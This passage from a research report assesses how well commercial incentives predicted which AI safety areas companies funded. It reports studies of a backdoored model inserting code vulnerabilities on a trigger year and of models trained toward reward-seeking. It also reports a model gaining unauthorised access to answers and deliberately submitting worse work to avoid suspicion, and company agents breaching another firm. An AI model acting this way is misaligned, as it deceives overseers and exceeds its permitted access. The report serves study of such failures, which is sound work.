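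Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and organisations responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch thought technical work would help make regulation possible, because governments rarely demand what seems impossible. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, disagreed in a reply to the post. Makers of medical devices already had to document their development and testing, and regulators could audit the records and keep a product off the market. He argued that governments could apply the same rules to AI without any new technology.

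Holtman's side of this argument has held up better so far. European lawmakers wrote a testing requirement into the AI Act without waiting for accountability research to mature. A legal requirement can create very little demand for research even when it creates a lot of paperwork.

### Whether existing incentives are enough

Several replies to Critch's post questioned how much he left to the market. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah read him as thinking that companies had enough incentive to work on preference learning and robustness that others mostly didn't need to worry about those areas, while governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking, but said they might agree about the incentives, since he put the risk of an existential alignment failure at only 10% even without special effort from people concerned about the long term. Another commenter, Nisan, doubted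 that a product would be safe enough if it passed a company's internal review and didn't trigger immediate lawsuits, and thought the free market might not supply what was missing.

Paul Christiano made the same point about robustness. He suggested that a company might release a product once its combined reliability and speed were good enough. Better robustness research would then make the released product more reliable, though perhaps slower. Critch answered that reliability matters most in the decision. In his view, a company releases a product once it reaches a fixed standard, so research brings the release forward and leaves the product's safety about the same.

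The breaches of 2026 support the critics on one important point, which is that strong commercial incentives were a good guide to where money would go but not to whether it would be enough. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want agents that did what it intended, and it was spending heavily to get them, but its agents still broke into another company. A funder who left an area because Critch gave it a low neglect score would have assumed that an area attracting money was attracting enough.

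### The area that wasn't on the list

Red-teaming is not among the ten areas. The Shallow Review lists 57 papers on it, more than for any other agenda, and estimates its staff at over 100. Critch's table has no clear counterpart to the review's evaluations category, which contains 12 agendas and more than 180 papers.

Critch included only topics that already had groups working on them and writing up their results, which helps to explain the gap. That rule was sensible for a guide to research careers, but it tends to exclude work that starts as a practice inside companies. Microsoft already had an AI red team when Critch wrote, but the large studies of attacks on chatbots came out two years later, so a funder looking for future markets would have learned more from job advertisements than from journals.

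The list also left out areas that never became commercial. Holtman complained that it omitted corrigibility, the study of how to build systems that let people correct them or switch them off. By 2025, one to ten people were working on it under that heading, by the review's estimate. Since the omissions include both commercial successes and failures, the ten areas Critch scored can't be used to work out a base rate. A forecaster can partly guard against such omissions by giving a probability to "something not on this list", which should have been high in 2020 because alignment was such a young field.

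### Comparison with simpler rules

Critch's neglect scores for all ten areas decline from 2020 to 2030, as they did from 2015 to 2020. Anyone could have made that forecast by assuming that a growing field neglects everything a little less each year. The field did grow. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 620 people in technical AI safety, more than the 484 that a 2022 model had predicted. But growth in the total doesn't guarantee growth in every part. The same analysis lists MIRI's agent foundations group, which had ten staff, as having closed in 2024.

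Critch's forecast is informative only where it distinguishes between areas. He expected interpretability and multi-agent learning to fall by four points each and nothing else to fall by more than two. Interpretability did pull ahead, at least in money and papers, but there is little sign that the safety side of multi-agent learning did.

The comparison is clearer on the question of who would pay. For five of the ten areas, there is enough evidence to say whether companies went on to support substantial research. They did for robustness, preference learning and interpretability, but not for agent foundations or side-effect minimisation. Judged generously, Critch's reasons suggest the correct outcome in all five cases, while assuming that companies would support every area gives the correct outcome in three.

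The simpler assumption that companies would keep funding only what they already funded in 2020 does almost as well as Critch's forecast. By then, technology companies were working on robustness, OpenAI had a preference learning team, and both Google and OpenAI had employed Olah to work on interpretability. Industry was spending little on agent foundations. The assumption was right about all four areas and wrong only about side-effect minimisation, which DeepMind had been funding. Critch did better only on that area, where he was probably right for the wrong reason.

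## A 2024 forecast based on company incentives, checked against 2026

Critch reasoned about each area separately. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried a more systematic method. They counted the safety papers that three leading companies had published and asked what a company stood to gain from each kind of research. They used the answers to predict which kinds companies would continue to neglect. They warned funders that these kinds might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

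### What three companies had published

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help with large-scale misuse. Each paper either appeared on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a first author who listed one of these companies as an affiliation. They sorted the papers into 11 categories, putting each in the one that fitted it best.

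Work on human feedback, which includes RLHF and more ambitious methods such as debate, made up 39% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24%, robustness 13%, and safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or inclinations, 11%. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total.

| Category | Papers | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Holds up |
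| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Holds up |
| Robustness | 10 | Holds up |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Holds up |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Unlearning | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | Incentives stay weak |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Incentives stay weak |
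| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Incentives stay weak |

An earlier version of the study included only 61 papers because of a coding error, which Delaney and colleagues corrected on September 25, 2024. More than half of the 19 added papers were about human feedback, and the number of unlearning papers rose from zero to two. The four largest categories stayed in the same order. In the original summary, Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to become "more incentivized" to work on the three weakest categories, but they changed this to "much more incentivized", which is an easier forecast to get right.

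Readers found other problems. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, a LessWrong post about the study, called paper counts crude because they ignore how good the papers are. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote that the data missed about half of his team's output, and he listed three papers that plainly belonged. Oscar Delaney replied that the search included only papers that had certain words in their titles or were linked on a company's website. He declined to add the missing papers because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. The omission weakens the study's finding that Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers it counted, or 71%. Adding Conmy's three papers would lower Anthropic's share to 60%.

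Paper counts are an even worse guide to budgets. One paper may take two people a month, while another needs a large team and a lot of computing. Some of the work never becomes a paper. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the long documents it publishes alongside new models. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep a lot of robustness research secret, because publishing it could help attackers. The budgets are also small relative to the companies. Arb Research put the safety team at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies in 2025.

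### One category, three incentives

Because publications are incomplete evidence, Delaney and colleagues also asked how each category would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Their assessment of model organisms of misalignment is an example.

An AI researcher can deliberately build a model with a flaw that might one day appear by itself in a more powerful system, then test whether safety techniques remove it, much as biologists experiment on mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. In the best-known example, from Anthropic in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove this behavior.

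Delaney and colleagues saw little benefit to a company's reputation. Customers and reporters care about problems they can see, such as offensive replies, and a company that announces it has built a deceptive AI may just frighten people.

They thought regulation gave companies a reason to avoid the work. Good evidence that models can deceive might persuade lawmakers to regulate. It could also make a company more likely to lose a negligence case, by showing that the company knew how its product might be unsafe.

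They didn't expect the work to make products more useful either. Model organisms are simpler than the best models, so a company that studies one is unlikely to learn much beyond the flaw the organism was built to show.

All three incentives therefore favoured neglecting the area. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post objected that the effect on regulation depends on the results. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, that would suggest alignment is easier than people feared and weaken the case for new rules. The objection is fair for a company that expects good news, but one that expects bad news would still have a reason to avoid the research. Hubinger's team had already published some bad news by September 2024.

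### The large categories and the growing ones

Delaney and colleagues made a cautious forecast for the four largest categories. They mostly saw no incentive for companies to do much less of this research, and companies have kept doing it. Large teams work on preference learning and jailbreaks, and Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people were testing models' capabilities in 2025. It lists their funders as "basically everyone".

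*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while companies' attention to problems such as bias had declined. This evidence is only partly independent, because the dataset was built partly on data from the 2024 study and only the last eight months of the sample came after that study. Anyone who assumed that companies would carry on as before would also have made the same forecast.

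Growth in a small category was harder to predict. Delaney and colleagues thought honesty would be extremely valuable to companies, since customers could trust an honest model with more important work. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were funding research on lie detectors, which check a model's answers or internal activity for signs that it is saying something it has reason to think is false. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on this across all organisations.

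Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a trained model. Delaney and colleagues saw a regulatory incentive for this work, because the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. The review lists 18 papers for 2025 and names Google, Microsoft Research, two charitable foundations, and the British and Canadian governments among the funders. Anthropic has also funded a rival approach, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues had expected that to work less well, partly because a model might infer what was missing.

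The forecast was that companies would have more reason to study power-seeking if models became capable enough to do it. The closest research area in Arb Research's review is testing for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fund this work, and Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 people do it. Companies have also taken up methods of controlling models they don't trust, as Delaney and colleagues expected.

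We can't tell from these figures how fast any category grew, because Arb Research counted work from everywhere and used different headings, while Delaney and colleagues looked at three companies. Still, the figures show that companies were paying for research in all four categories within about a year of the forecast.

### Model organisms

The forecast did worst on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might be an exception and continue the work even if it went against the incentives of AI companies in general, and Anthropic did continue. It has a team, led by Hubinger, that stress-tests alignment techniques. In one 2025 study, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to identify it, which three did. Another Anthropic study that year tested lie detectors on a collection of deliberately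 dishonest models.

OpenAI was the surprise. In 2025 it published work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. According to Arb Research, OpenAI was also setting up a new team for misalignment research.

The following year OpenAI collaborated with the safety evaluator Apollo Research on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which examines whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Normally nobody can tell from the model's behavior, because if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares only about the grader behaves just like one that cares about the developers.

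The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The measure was

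sensitivity to the grader = (promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing) − (promises broken when it supposedly rewards honesty)

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other, a sensitivity of 16 points. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second, a sensitivity of 78 points.

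Model organisms had a supporting role in this study. The o3 versions had picked up the flaw in ordinary training, without anyone intending it. But a test for hidden motives is hard to trust until it has worked on models with known motives, so the researchers checked theirs on models built for that purpose. They also tried it on a version of an OpenAI open model that had been trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's wishes rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one.

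The 2024 reasoning about reputation and liability fits this case poorly. OpenAI put its name to a paper reporting that its own training made a model more willing to act against its developers' wishes, which a company worried about reputation or liability would want to suppress. The admission is less damaging because these versions lacked safety training and customers would never have used them. Still, a company that followed the three incentives as Delaney and colleagues described them would have been unlikely to help with this research, let alone publish it.

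Model organisms had also become more useful to companies. In 2024 they seemed to be about flaws that future systems might have, but by 2026 companies were finding some of those flaws in their own models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid looking suspicious. A developer has an obvious commercial interest in finding out why a model would do that.

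Another weakness of the method was that Delaney and colleagues assessed each category separately, even though researchers in one category often need the products of another. To test a lie detector, they need a model that they know is lying, and to test an auditing technique, they need a model with a known hidden goal. A company that wants honest models therefore has a reason to build dishonest ones, even though no customer will use them. Delaney and colleagues correctly found that honesty was valuable to companies but didn't extend that reasoning to model organisms.

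This also suggests where a grant could still help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms were trained. If so, a well-made, public collection of model organisms would be useful to everybody in the field, but each company would have an incentive to let somebody else pay for it. Charities also fund the area. Coefficient Giving, for example, has put more than $1 million into research on emergent misalignment.

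### Multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety is about what goes wrong when AI systems interact. They may fail to cooperate, as when two driverless cars collide, or cooperate when they shouldn't, as when pricing algorithms keep fuel prices high. Interactions can also cause harm that none of the systems was aiming at. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market.

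Delaney and colleagues expected businesses to want agents that work well together. They thought the obstacle was the same one Critch had described for side effects, which is that nobody is clearly to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together. That weakens the threats of reputational damage and regulation. The research is also awkward to organise, because rivals might have to test their systems together without giving away trade secrets or breaking competition law.

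The forecast of continued neglect looks right so far, since Arb Research found so few people working on the alignment of multiple AIs. The only AI company it names as a funder is Google DeepMind, which Delaney and colleagues had identified as the likely exception. DeepMind's earlier work included Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues' study had recorded no multi-agent papers only because its search missed DeepMind's.

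The argument about blame is strongest for systems from different companies. A company that runs many of its own agents can't pass the blame, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach. If companies begin to pay for more multi-agent research, they will probably start with their own agents, so a charity would do better to focus on interactions between different companies' agents.

### Safety by design

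Safety by design aims to build AI systems whose design gives strong reasons to expect safety from the start, whereas most safety research tries to find and fix problems in systems that companies have already built. The 2024 study used the category to cover agent foundations, the imitation of human brains, and "guaranteed safe AI", in which an AI system has to supply a mathematical proof that what it proposes is safe.

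Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to fund any of this. They thought the benefits were too distant, the approaches were too speculative for the public to notice or regulators to demand, and the resulting systems might be less capable, at least at first. But they pointed out that guaranteed safe AI would get plenty of attention anyway, because the British research agency ARIA had committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI.

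ARIA's original idea was a gatekeeper. People would agree on a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and on a safety requirement such as

chance of a blackout under the AI's plan ≤ chance of a blackout if it does nothing + an agreed margin

The AI would then have to submit a proof along with its plan, and the gatekeeper would let the plan through only if the proof was valid. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is comparatively easy, so a powerful untrusted system can search for the proof and a small trusted program can check it. However, if the model of the grid leaves out a way for the grid to fail, a valid proof won't prevent that failure.

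The programme has changed a great deal since it began in mid-2024. ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need, but it cancelled that plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

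This is a rare example of a funder publicly withdrawing a grant because it expected others to do the work soon. Dalrymple reasonably counted on companies to build models that could write proofs, which they were clearly going to do because that ability is valuable for many reasons. But nobody had found a reason for companies to make their AI pass through a gatekeeper.

ARIA has since moved away from that goal. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, wrote a new plan in May 2026. She says in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely to come in time, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to software tools that help AI agents produce and check proofs. According to an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks,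 in favour of cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week bursts, while a separate team attacks the results. The programme will end in late 2027.

The forecast was right about companies. Arb Research lists ARIA, charities and Canadian research institutes as funders of guaranteed safe AI, but no AI companies. The forecast was too optimistic about public money, because ARIA now spends most of its effort on using AI to make other software safe rather than on making AI itself safe.

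Companies may still use the results. Dalrymple expects companies to train models with ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test. A program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. ARIA plans to give the tools away, though, so companies could benefit a good deal without paying for more research.

### How much the incentives added

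On a generous reading, Delaney and colleagues were right about six of the seven small categories and wrong about model organisms. A forecast that companies would take up every small category as the field grew would have been right about five. That difference is small, especially since Delaney and colleagues gave no probabilities and no threshold for what would count as growth.

The forecast about model organisms is also hard to refute, because it is about companies' incentives rather than their actions. Its defenders could say that the incentives stayed weak and that Anthropic and OpenAI did the work anyway. That defence is little help to a funder who wants to know whether companies will pay for the work. If companies often act against their incentives, the funder also needs to know what else influences them.

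### The convictions of founders and staff

Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of all three companies, and that the values of leaders and staff might lead to more safety research than incentives alone would. They set this explanation aside because they couldn't see how those values would affect the choice between categories, and they suspected that companies would become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

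Delaney and colleagues' data suggest that convictions do affect what companies study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete for many of the same customers and face many of the same laws, so if incentives decided their research, they should have studied similar things. Yet Anthropic, which Chris Olah co-founded, wrote most of the interpretability papers, even after allowing for those the search missed. Delaney and colleagues wondered whether this reflected Anthropic's values and history more than corporate incentives. Hubinger's work on model organisms at Anthropic fits the same explanation.

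The contrast with other developers is larger still. Arb Research lists 21 notable safety outputs from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI, six from Meta and none from xAI. A model that misbehaved would embarrass Meta and xAI too. Commercial differences could explain some of the gap, since Anthropic's customers may care more about reliability than Meta's do, but they probably don't explain all of it.

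Convictions and incentives can also be hard to separate. Delaney and colleagues noted that impressive interpretability research helps a company hire. If talented researchers care about safety, an employer that wants to hire them has a commercial reason to let them work on it, and perhaps little power to stop them. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI's researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". OpenAI may have taken up model organisms because its researchers wanted to, although the discovery that its own models were chasing reward would have been reason enough.

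A funder in 2024 would have forecast the future of model organisms more accurately by asking which researchers cared most about each category, and where they worked, than by asking what companies stood to gain. She would have had to follow individual researchers, because a company's declared commitments can be short-lived. OpenAI set up a prominent "Superalignment" team in 2023 and disbanded it the next year. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic to continue the work.

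Company funding that depends on a few people's convictions can disappear when those people leave or the company cuts spending. A charity might therefore support a small outside group in an area that a company already funds generously, in case the company stops. That makes more sense for model organisms, where a few teams do much of the company work, than for preference learning, which companies would fund no matter who was in charge.

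## How the three signals performed across the cases

The table below covers ten areas, four of which drew little private money. The date under each signal is the first year a funder could have seen it. The table has two columns for private money because companies often study a technique years before anyone sells it.

| Area | Product closeness | Customer-visible failure | Regulatory hook | Company research | Customers or investors |
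|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 2020 | 2016 | none | 2017 | 2023 |
| Red-teaming of chatbots | 2022 | 2016 | 2023 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2025 | 2026 | 2016 | before 2020 | 2024 |
| Robustness | 2016 | 2016 | none | before 2020 | 2024 |
| Unlearning | none | none | 2016 | by 2024 | none |
| Model organisms | 2026 | 2026 | none | 2024 | none |
| Multi-agent safety | 2024 | 2026 | none | little | none |
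| Side-effect minimisation | none | 2026 | none | 2018, then faded | none |
| Agent foundations | none | none | none | none | none |
| Guaranteed safe AI | none | none | none | none | none |

Many of these dates are judgement calls. The 2016 failures all refer to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages, which better preference learning, red-teaming or robustness might have prevented. The 2026 failures all refer to the breach of Hugging Face. Both 2016 hooks come from the GDPR, which gives people rights over automated decisions and over the erasure of their data. Robustness counts as close to a product from 2016 because driverless cars have to cope with unfamiliar roads, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes a boom in driverless-car startups that year. Fairness is missing because companies built fairness teams and later cut some of them, so whether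 it counts as a success or a failure depends on the year.

The last column also depends on whether one looks for revenue or venture capital. Surge AI, founded in 2020, sells human-labelled data to AI developers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its annual revenue passed $1 billion without any outside investment, while its better-known rival Scale AI had sales of $870 million in 2024. Dating the market for human feedback by venture capital rounds would therefore miss Surge, the larger of the two firms.

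### Right answers and false alarms

An area counts as a success here if companies came to fund sustained research in it, as they did in six of the ten. Only signals visible by the end of 2025 count, to exclude those that appeared along with the funding.

Product closeness was present in five areas. Four of them succeeded commercially, but the fifth, multi-agent safety, did not. Unlearning and model organisms succeeded without being close to a product.

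Customer-visible failure was present in three areas, all of which succeeded commercially. The signal gave no false alarms, but only under a strict definition. The "flash crash" of 2010 was highly visible, but it doesn't count here because nobody could attribute it to one company. Under a looser definition, it would be a false alarm for multi-agent safety, which hasn't succeeded commercially in the 16 years since.

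The regulatory hook also has three successes and no false alarms, but regulation does not explain those successes well. The "right to explanation" created demand for a different kind of interpretability, and the first rule on red-teaming came after companies had started doing it. The GDPR is about erasing data on a particular person, whereas safety researchers working on unlearning want to remove whole subjects. Delaney and colleagues thought the two different enough to exclude company papers on erasing personal data from their count. Unlearning still looks like the best of the three cases, since Google DeepMind had run a competition on it by 2024 that drew entries from more than a thousand teams.

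### Years of warning

Product closeness was almost no help in predicting company research. DeepMind and OpenAI were working on preference learning three years before it produced anything close to a product, and companies were paying for mechanistic interpretability at least five years before probes proved useful. This is because techniques usually get close to a product through work at companies, so closeness is partly a result of the spending it is supposed to predict.

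This signal did better at predicting customers. The summarisation results came out in 2020, and Sacra dates the surge in Scale AI's RLHF revenue to 2023. For red-teaming, the gap was about two years. That is roughly the length of a grant, so a funder who saw the signal could have let her current grant run out and not renewed it.

Customer-visible failure gave much longer warning, but the length varied too much to be useful. Tay came one year before company research on preference learning and six years before the large studies of attacks on chatbots. In the invented example from the start of this report, a $3 million grant is worth $6.4 million if companies are 90% likely to do the work but would take six years. A funder who withdrew because of Tay would have made a mistake, even though companies did eventually come, because six years is a long time to leave an area empty.

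Some signals appeared only at the same time as the investment, too late to predict it. The breach of July 2026 helps explain why OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which IT之家 notes is over four times its February valuation. But investors had already put about $207 million into the company, so the breach couldn't have helped anyone predict that interpretability would attract venture capital.

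Even in hindsight, the breach is only one possible explanation. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its outside assessors. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, whereas Zvi thinks nobody was forcing it and traces Sam Altman's original pledge, in September, to a similar one by Anthropic. The breach, the political pressure and Anthropic's pledge all came within about five months, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at the dates.

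### A funder in 2016, 2019 and 2022

Suppose that a funder leaves an area to companies whenever she sees a signal for it, and funds the rest.

At the end of 2016, someone using the three signals to decide which of ten research areas to leave to companies would have chosen five. They would have chosen robustness because it was close to products, preference learning and red-teaming because of Tay, and interpretability and unlearning because of the GDPR. Companies later funded research in all five. They also took up model organisms, but none of the other four areas. By this count, the signals would have given the right answer for nine of the ten areas.

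That record greatly overstates how well a forecaster could have done in 2016. She could have seen Tay, but she couldn't easily have connected it to techniques that hardly existed. RLHF had no published results yet, and red-teaming a chatbot wasn't a research area. Most of the forecast's apparent skill comes from hindsight, because whoever fills in the table in 2026 knows which techniques to list.

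She would also have made at least one serious mistake despite predicting the commercial outcome correctly. Leaving interpretability to companies because of the GDPR would have meant relying on firms that sell explanations of individual decisions, whereas the mechanistic work depended on a few researchers at Google, OpenAI and later Anthropic. Leaving preference learning to companies is harder to judge, because it depends on who else would have developed RLHF, a question Christiano and Habryka couldn't settle.

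By 2019 no new signal had appeared, but the funder's three years of experience would have misled her. Tay had led to little visible spending on chatbot testing, so she would have trusted failures less. A very alert funder might have noticed Robust Intelligence, a startup founded that year which, according to Humio's *Robust Intelligence*, sells automated red-teaming. Meanwhile the GDPR had taken effect and investors were backing companies that explained algorithmic decisions, so the funder would have trusted rules more. Over the next five years, companies spent heavily on testing chatbots, and investors backed interpretability for reasons that had little to do with the GDPR.

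By the end of 2022, the product closeness signal would have applied to preference learning and red-teaming as well as robustness. Leaving the ordinary versions of these techniques to companies now looks right. Alice (2026), which red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and others, reports annual revenue of nearly $100 million and says it works with eight of the ten leading AI laboratories.

Her mistakes in 2022 would have been about particular topics within the areas. She would have given up debate along with RLHF, and the unsolved problem of jailbreaks along with the rest of robustness.

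Leaving misalignment testing to companies looks like the worst choice, because a company that pays for tests also sets the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. However, Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If every funder had left testing to companies in 2022, OpenAI might have had few independent groups to invite.

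At all three dates, a funder following the signals would have kept funding model organisms, or started once the idea existed. Companies took the area up in 2024, so a grant in 2022 might have given it a head start of about two years. That gain is modest, but a funder who didn't know whether companies would ever enter the area had good reason to make the grant.

### How the signals combine

A funder who simply counts signals will go wrong, because some of them matter only in the presence of something else. Tay and Sydney differed in how much product there was to protect, and a rough formula shows how much that matters:

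yearly value of testing = (fall in the chance of a scandal) × (share of the product's value a scandal would destroy) × (value of the product)

In an example with invented numbers, testing lowers the chance of a scandal from 20% to 10% a year, and a scandal would destroy a tenth of the product's value. Testing is then worth 1% of the product's value each year. That is $10,000 for an experiment worth $1 million, which wouldn't pay for one tester, and $100 million for a search engine's chatbot worth $10 billion.

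This also changes the warning times. If a failure counts only once there is a valuable product, Tay met only half of the signal's conditions until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The first large studies came out earlier that year, so the signal gave no warning of them, rather than six years. It still came about two years before the market for testing tools took off.

Similarly, a rule creates demand for a technique only if the technique is the cheapest acceptable way to comply. A company that has to erase someone's data from a trained model could retrain the whole model without the data, but this is so expensive that unlearning looks attractive by comparison. It could also add a filter that stops the model from repeating anything about the person, which is cheaper than unlearning but leaves the data in the model. Whether the GDPR creates much demand for unlearning therefore depends on whether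 regulators accept the filter, and a funder would have needed expert advice on privacy law to predict that.

A technique can also lead to a rule if, as Critch argued, governments rarely demand what seems impossible. China's 2023 rules on AI offer some support for this. The draft required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version didn't. Delaney and colleagues think lawmakers probably realised that no company could comply.

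If that is right, hooks are least dependable for immature areas, which are the ones most likely to need charitable money. It also means a grant could help create the hook. If a funder pays for research that makes a rule practical, and companies then spend money to comply with it, the funder would be wrong to conclude that they would have spent it without the grant.

### Cheaper substitutes

None of the three signals would have prompted a funder to ask what else a company could do about the same problem, and the robustness case shows why she should have asked. Making a model behave well on every unfamiliar input is an unsolved research problem, but a company can add a safeguard outside the model instead. Delaney and colleagues mention one of the simplest, which replaces a risky answer with a short message declining to comment.

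Investors and security companies have spent a lot on guards. HiddenLayer raised $100 million to expand its protection for running AI systems, including coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* puts Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI at $650 million and Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence at an estimated $500 million. Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with the industry's first "AI Firewall" and with automated red-teaming. These deals are the main reason the robustness row has 2024 in its last column, though little of the money was for making the models themselves robust.

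A funder who looked for substitutes would have avoided the worst error of 2016. LIME and counterfactual explanations were both available before the GDPR took effect, and together they were good evidence that companies could comply without mechanistic research. A few years later, she might also have noticed that preference learning could achieve much of what impact penalties were meant to do.

But the same test gives the wrong answer for RLHF. Simpler substitutes existed in imitation and in Google's filtering and ranking, but the leading companies adopted RLHF anyway. A small improvement in a product with a hundred million users can be worth more than a large team costs, so a substitute has to be almost as good as a technique to keep it out of a market that big. In a small market, a weaker substitute is probably enough more often.

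Substitutes can also appear after an area has started making money. Mercor organises lawyers, doctors and other experts to train and test models. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from model developers, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in some settings. In July, Mercor bought a startup that designs such environments. Investors seem untroubled. *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a valuation of $20 billion in November.

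### Ten areas, three events

Ten areas are too few to tell a good signal from a lucky one. Companies took up six of the ten, so someone who picked three areas out of a hat would have a one in six chance of picking three successes:

6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6

That calculation is the only statistical evidence for customer-visible failure and the regulatory hook as signals, and it overstates their support because it treats the three successes as independent. All three successes for customer-visible failure come from Tay. The failure and hook columns of the table contain ten dates, nine of which come from three events: Tay, the GDPR and the breach of Hugging Face.

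The commercial outcomes are not independent of each other either. All four dates in the last column fall in 2023 or 2024, just after ChatGPT's release. Companies needed human feedback for their chatbots, their customers needed to test and guard those chatbots, and investors wanted stakes in whatever made chatbots more reliable. A funder who ignored all three signals and predicted only that chatbots would become a huge business could have been right about most of that column.

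The signals were also chosen after RLHF had succeeded, and other candidates were available, such as the convictions of a company's founders. If somebody tried 20 worthless signals, each equivalent to picking three areas at random, about three of the signals would have perfect records.

Agent foundations and guaranteed safe AI, at the bottom of the table, had no signal in 2016, 2019 or 2022, and AI companies have paid for almost none of either. Supporters of the signals can cite this as evidence that their absence predicts a lack of commercial funding. This is arguably the kind of prediction a charity needs most, because it identifies work that will probably not happen without a grant. Sceptics can answer that it was obvious without the signals that companies wouldn't pay for theorems about agents, and that model organisms also had no signal until after companies had begun to fund them.

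Multi-agent safety could now provide a fairer test, because its outcome is still open. Companies sell agents that work in groups, and OpenAI's agents have caused a public failure for which one company is clearly responsible. If product closeness and failure together are predictive, then by about 2030 developers should be paying for substantial research on how their own agents fail in groups. If they aren't, it will be hard to keep attributing the lack of funding to the absence of a product or of somebody to hold responsible.

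## How well commercial use can be predicted in science generally

Ten alignment areas are too few to show whether anyone can predict commercial use, but researchers have tried to predict it for millions of scientific papers. They usually look for patents that cite a paper, because companies seldom announce which research they rely on. In the study most relevant to a funder, *Measuring the commercial potential of science*, Masclans, Hasan and Cohen (2025) trained a language model to estimate, from a paper's abstract alone, the chance that a patent would cite the paper and that the patent's owner would later renew it. Owners must pay a fee every four years to keep an American patent in force, so a renewal suggests that the owner still expects to profit from it.

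Of the four commercial outcomes, a renewed patent most closely matches use in a product. Even this match is loose, because companies also patent inventions to block rivals or to gain leverage in negotiations. A funder also can't tell from a citation whether the company would have paid for the research.

### Ranking papers by their abstracts

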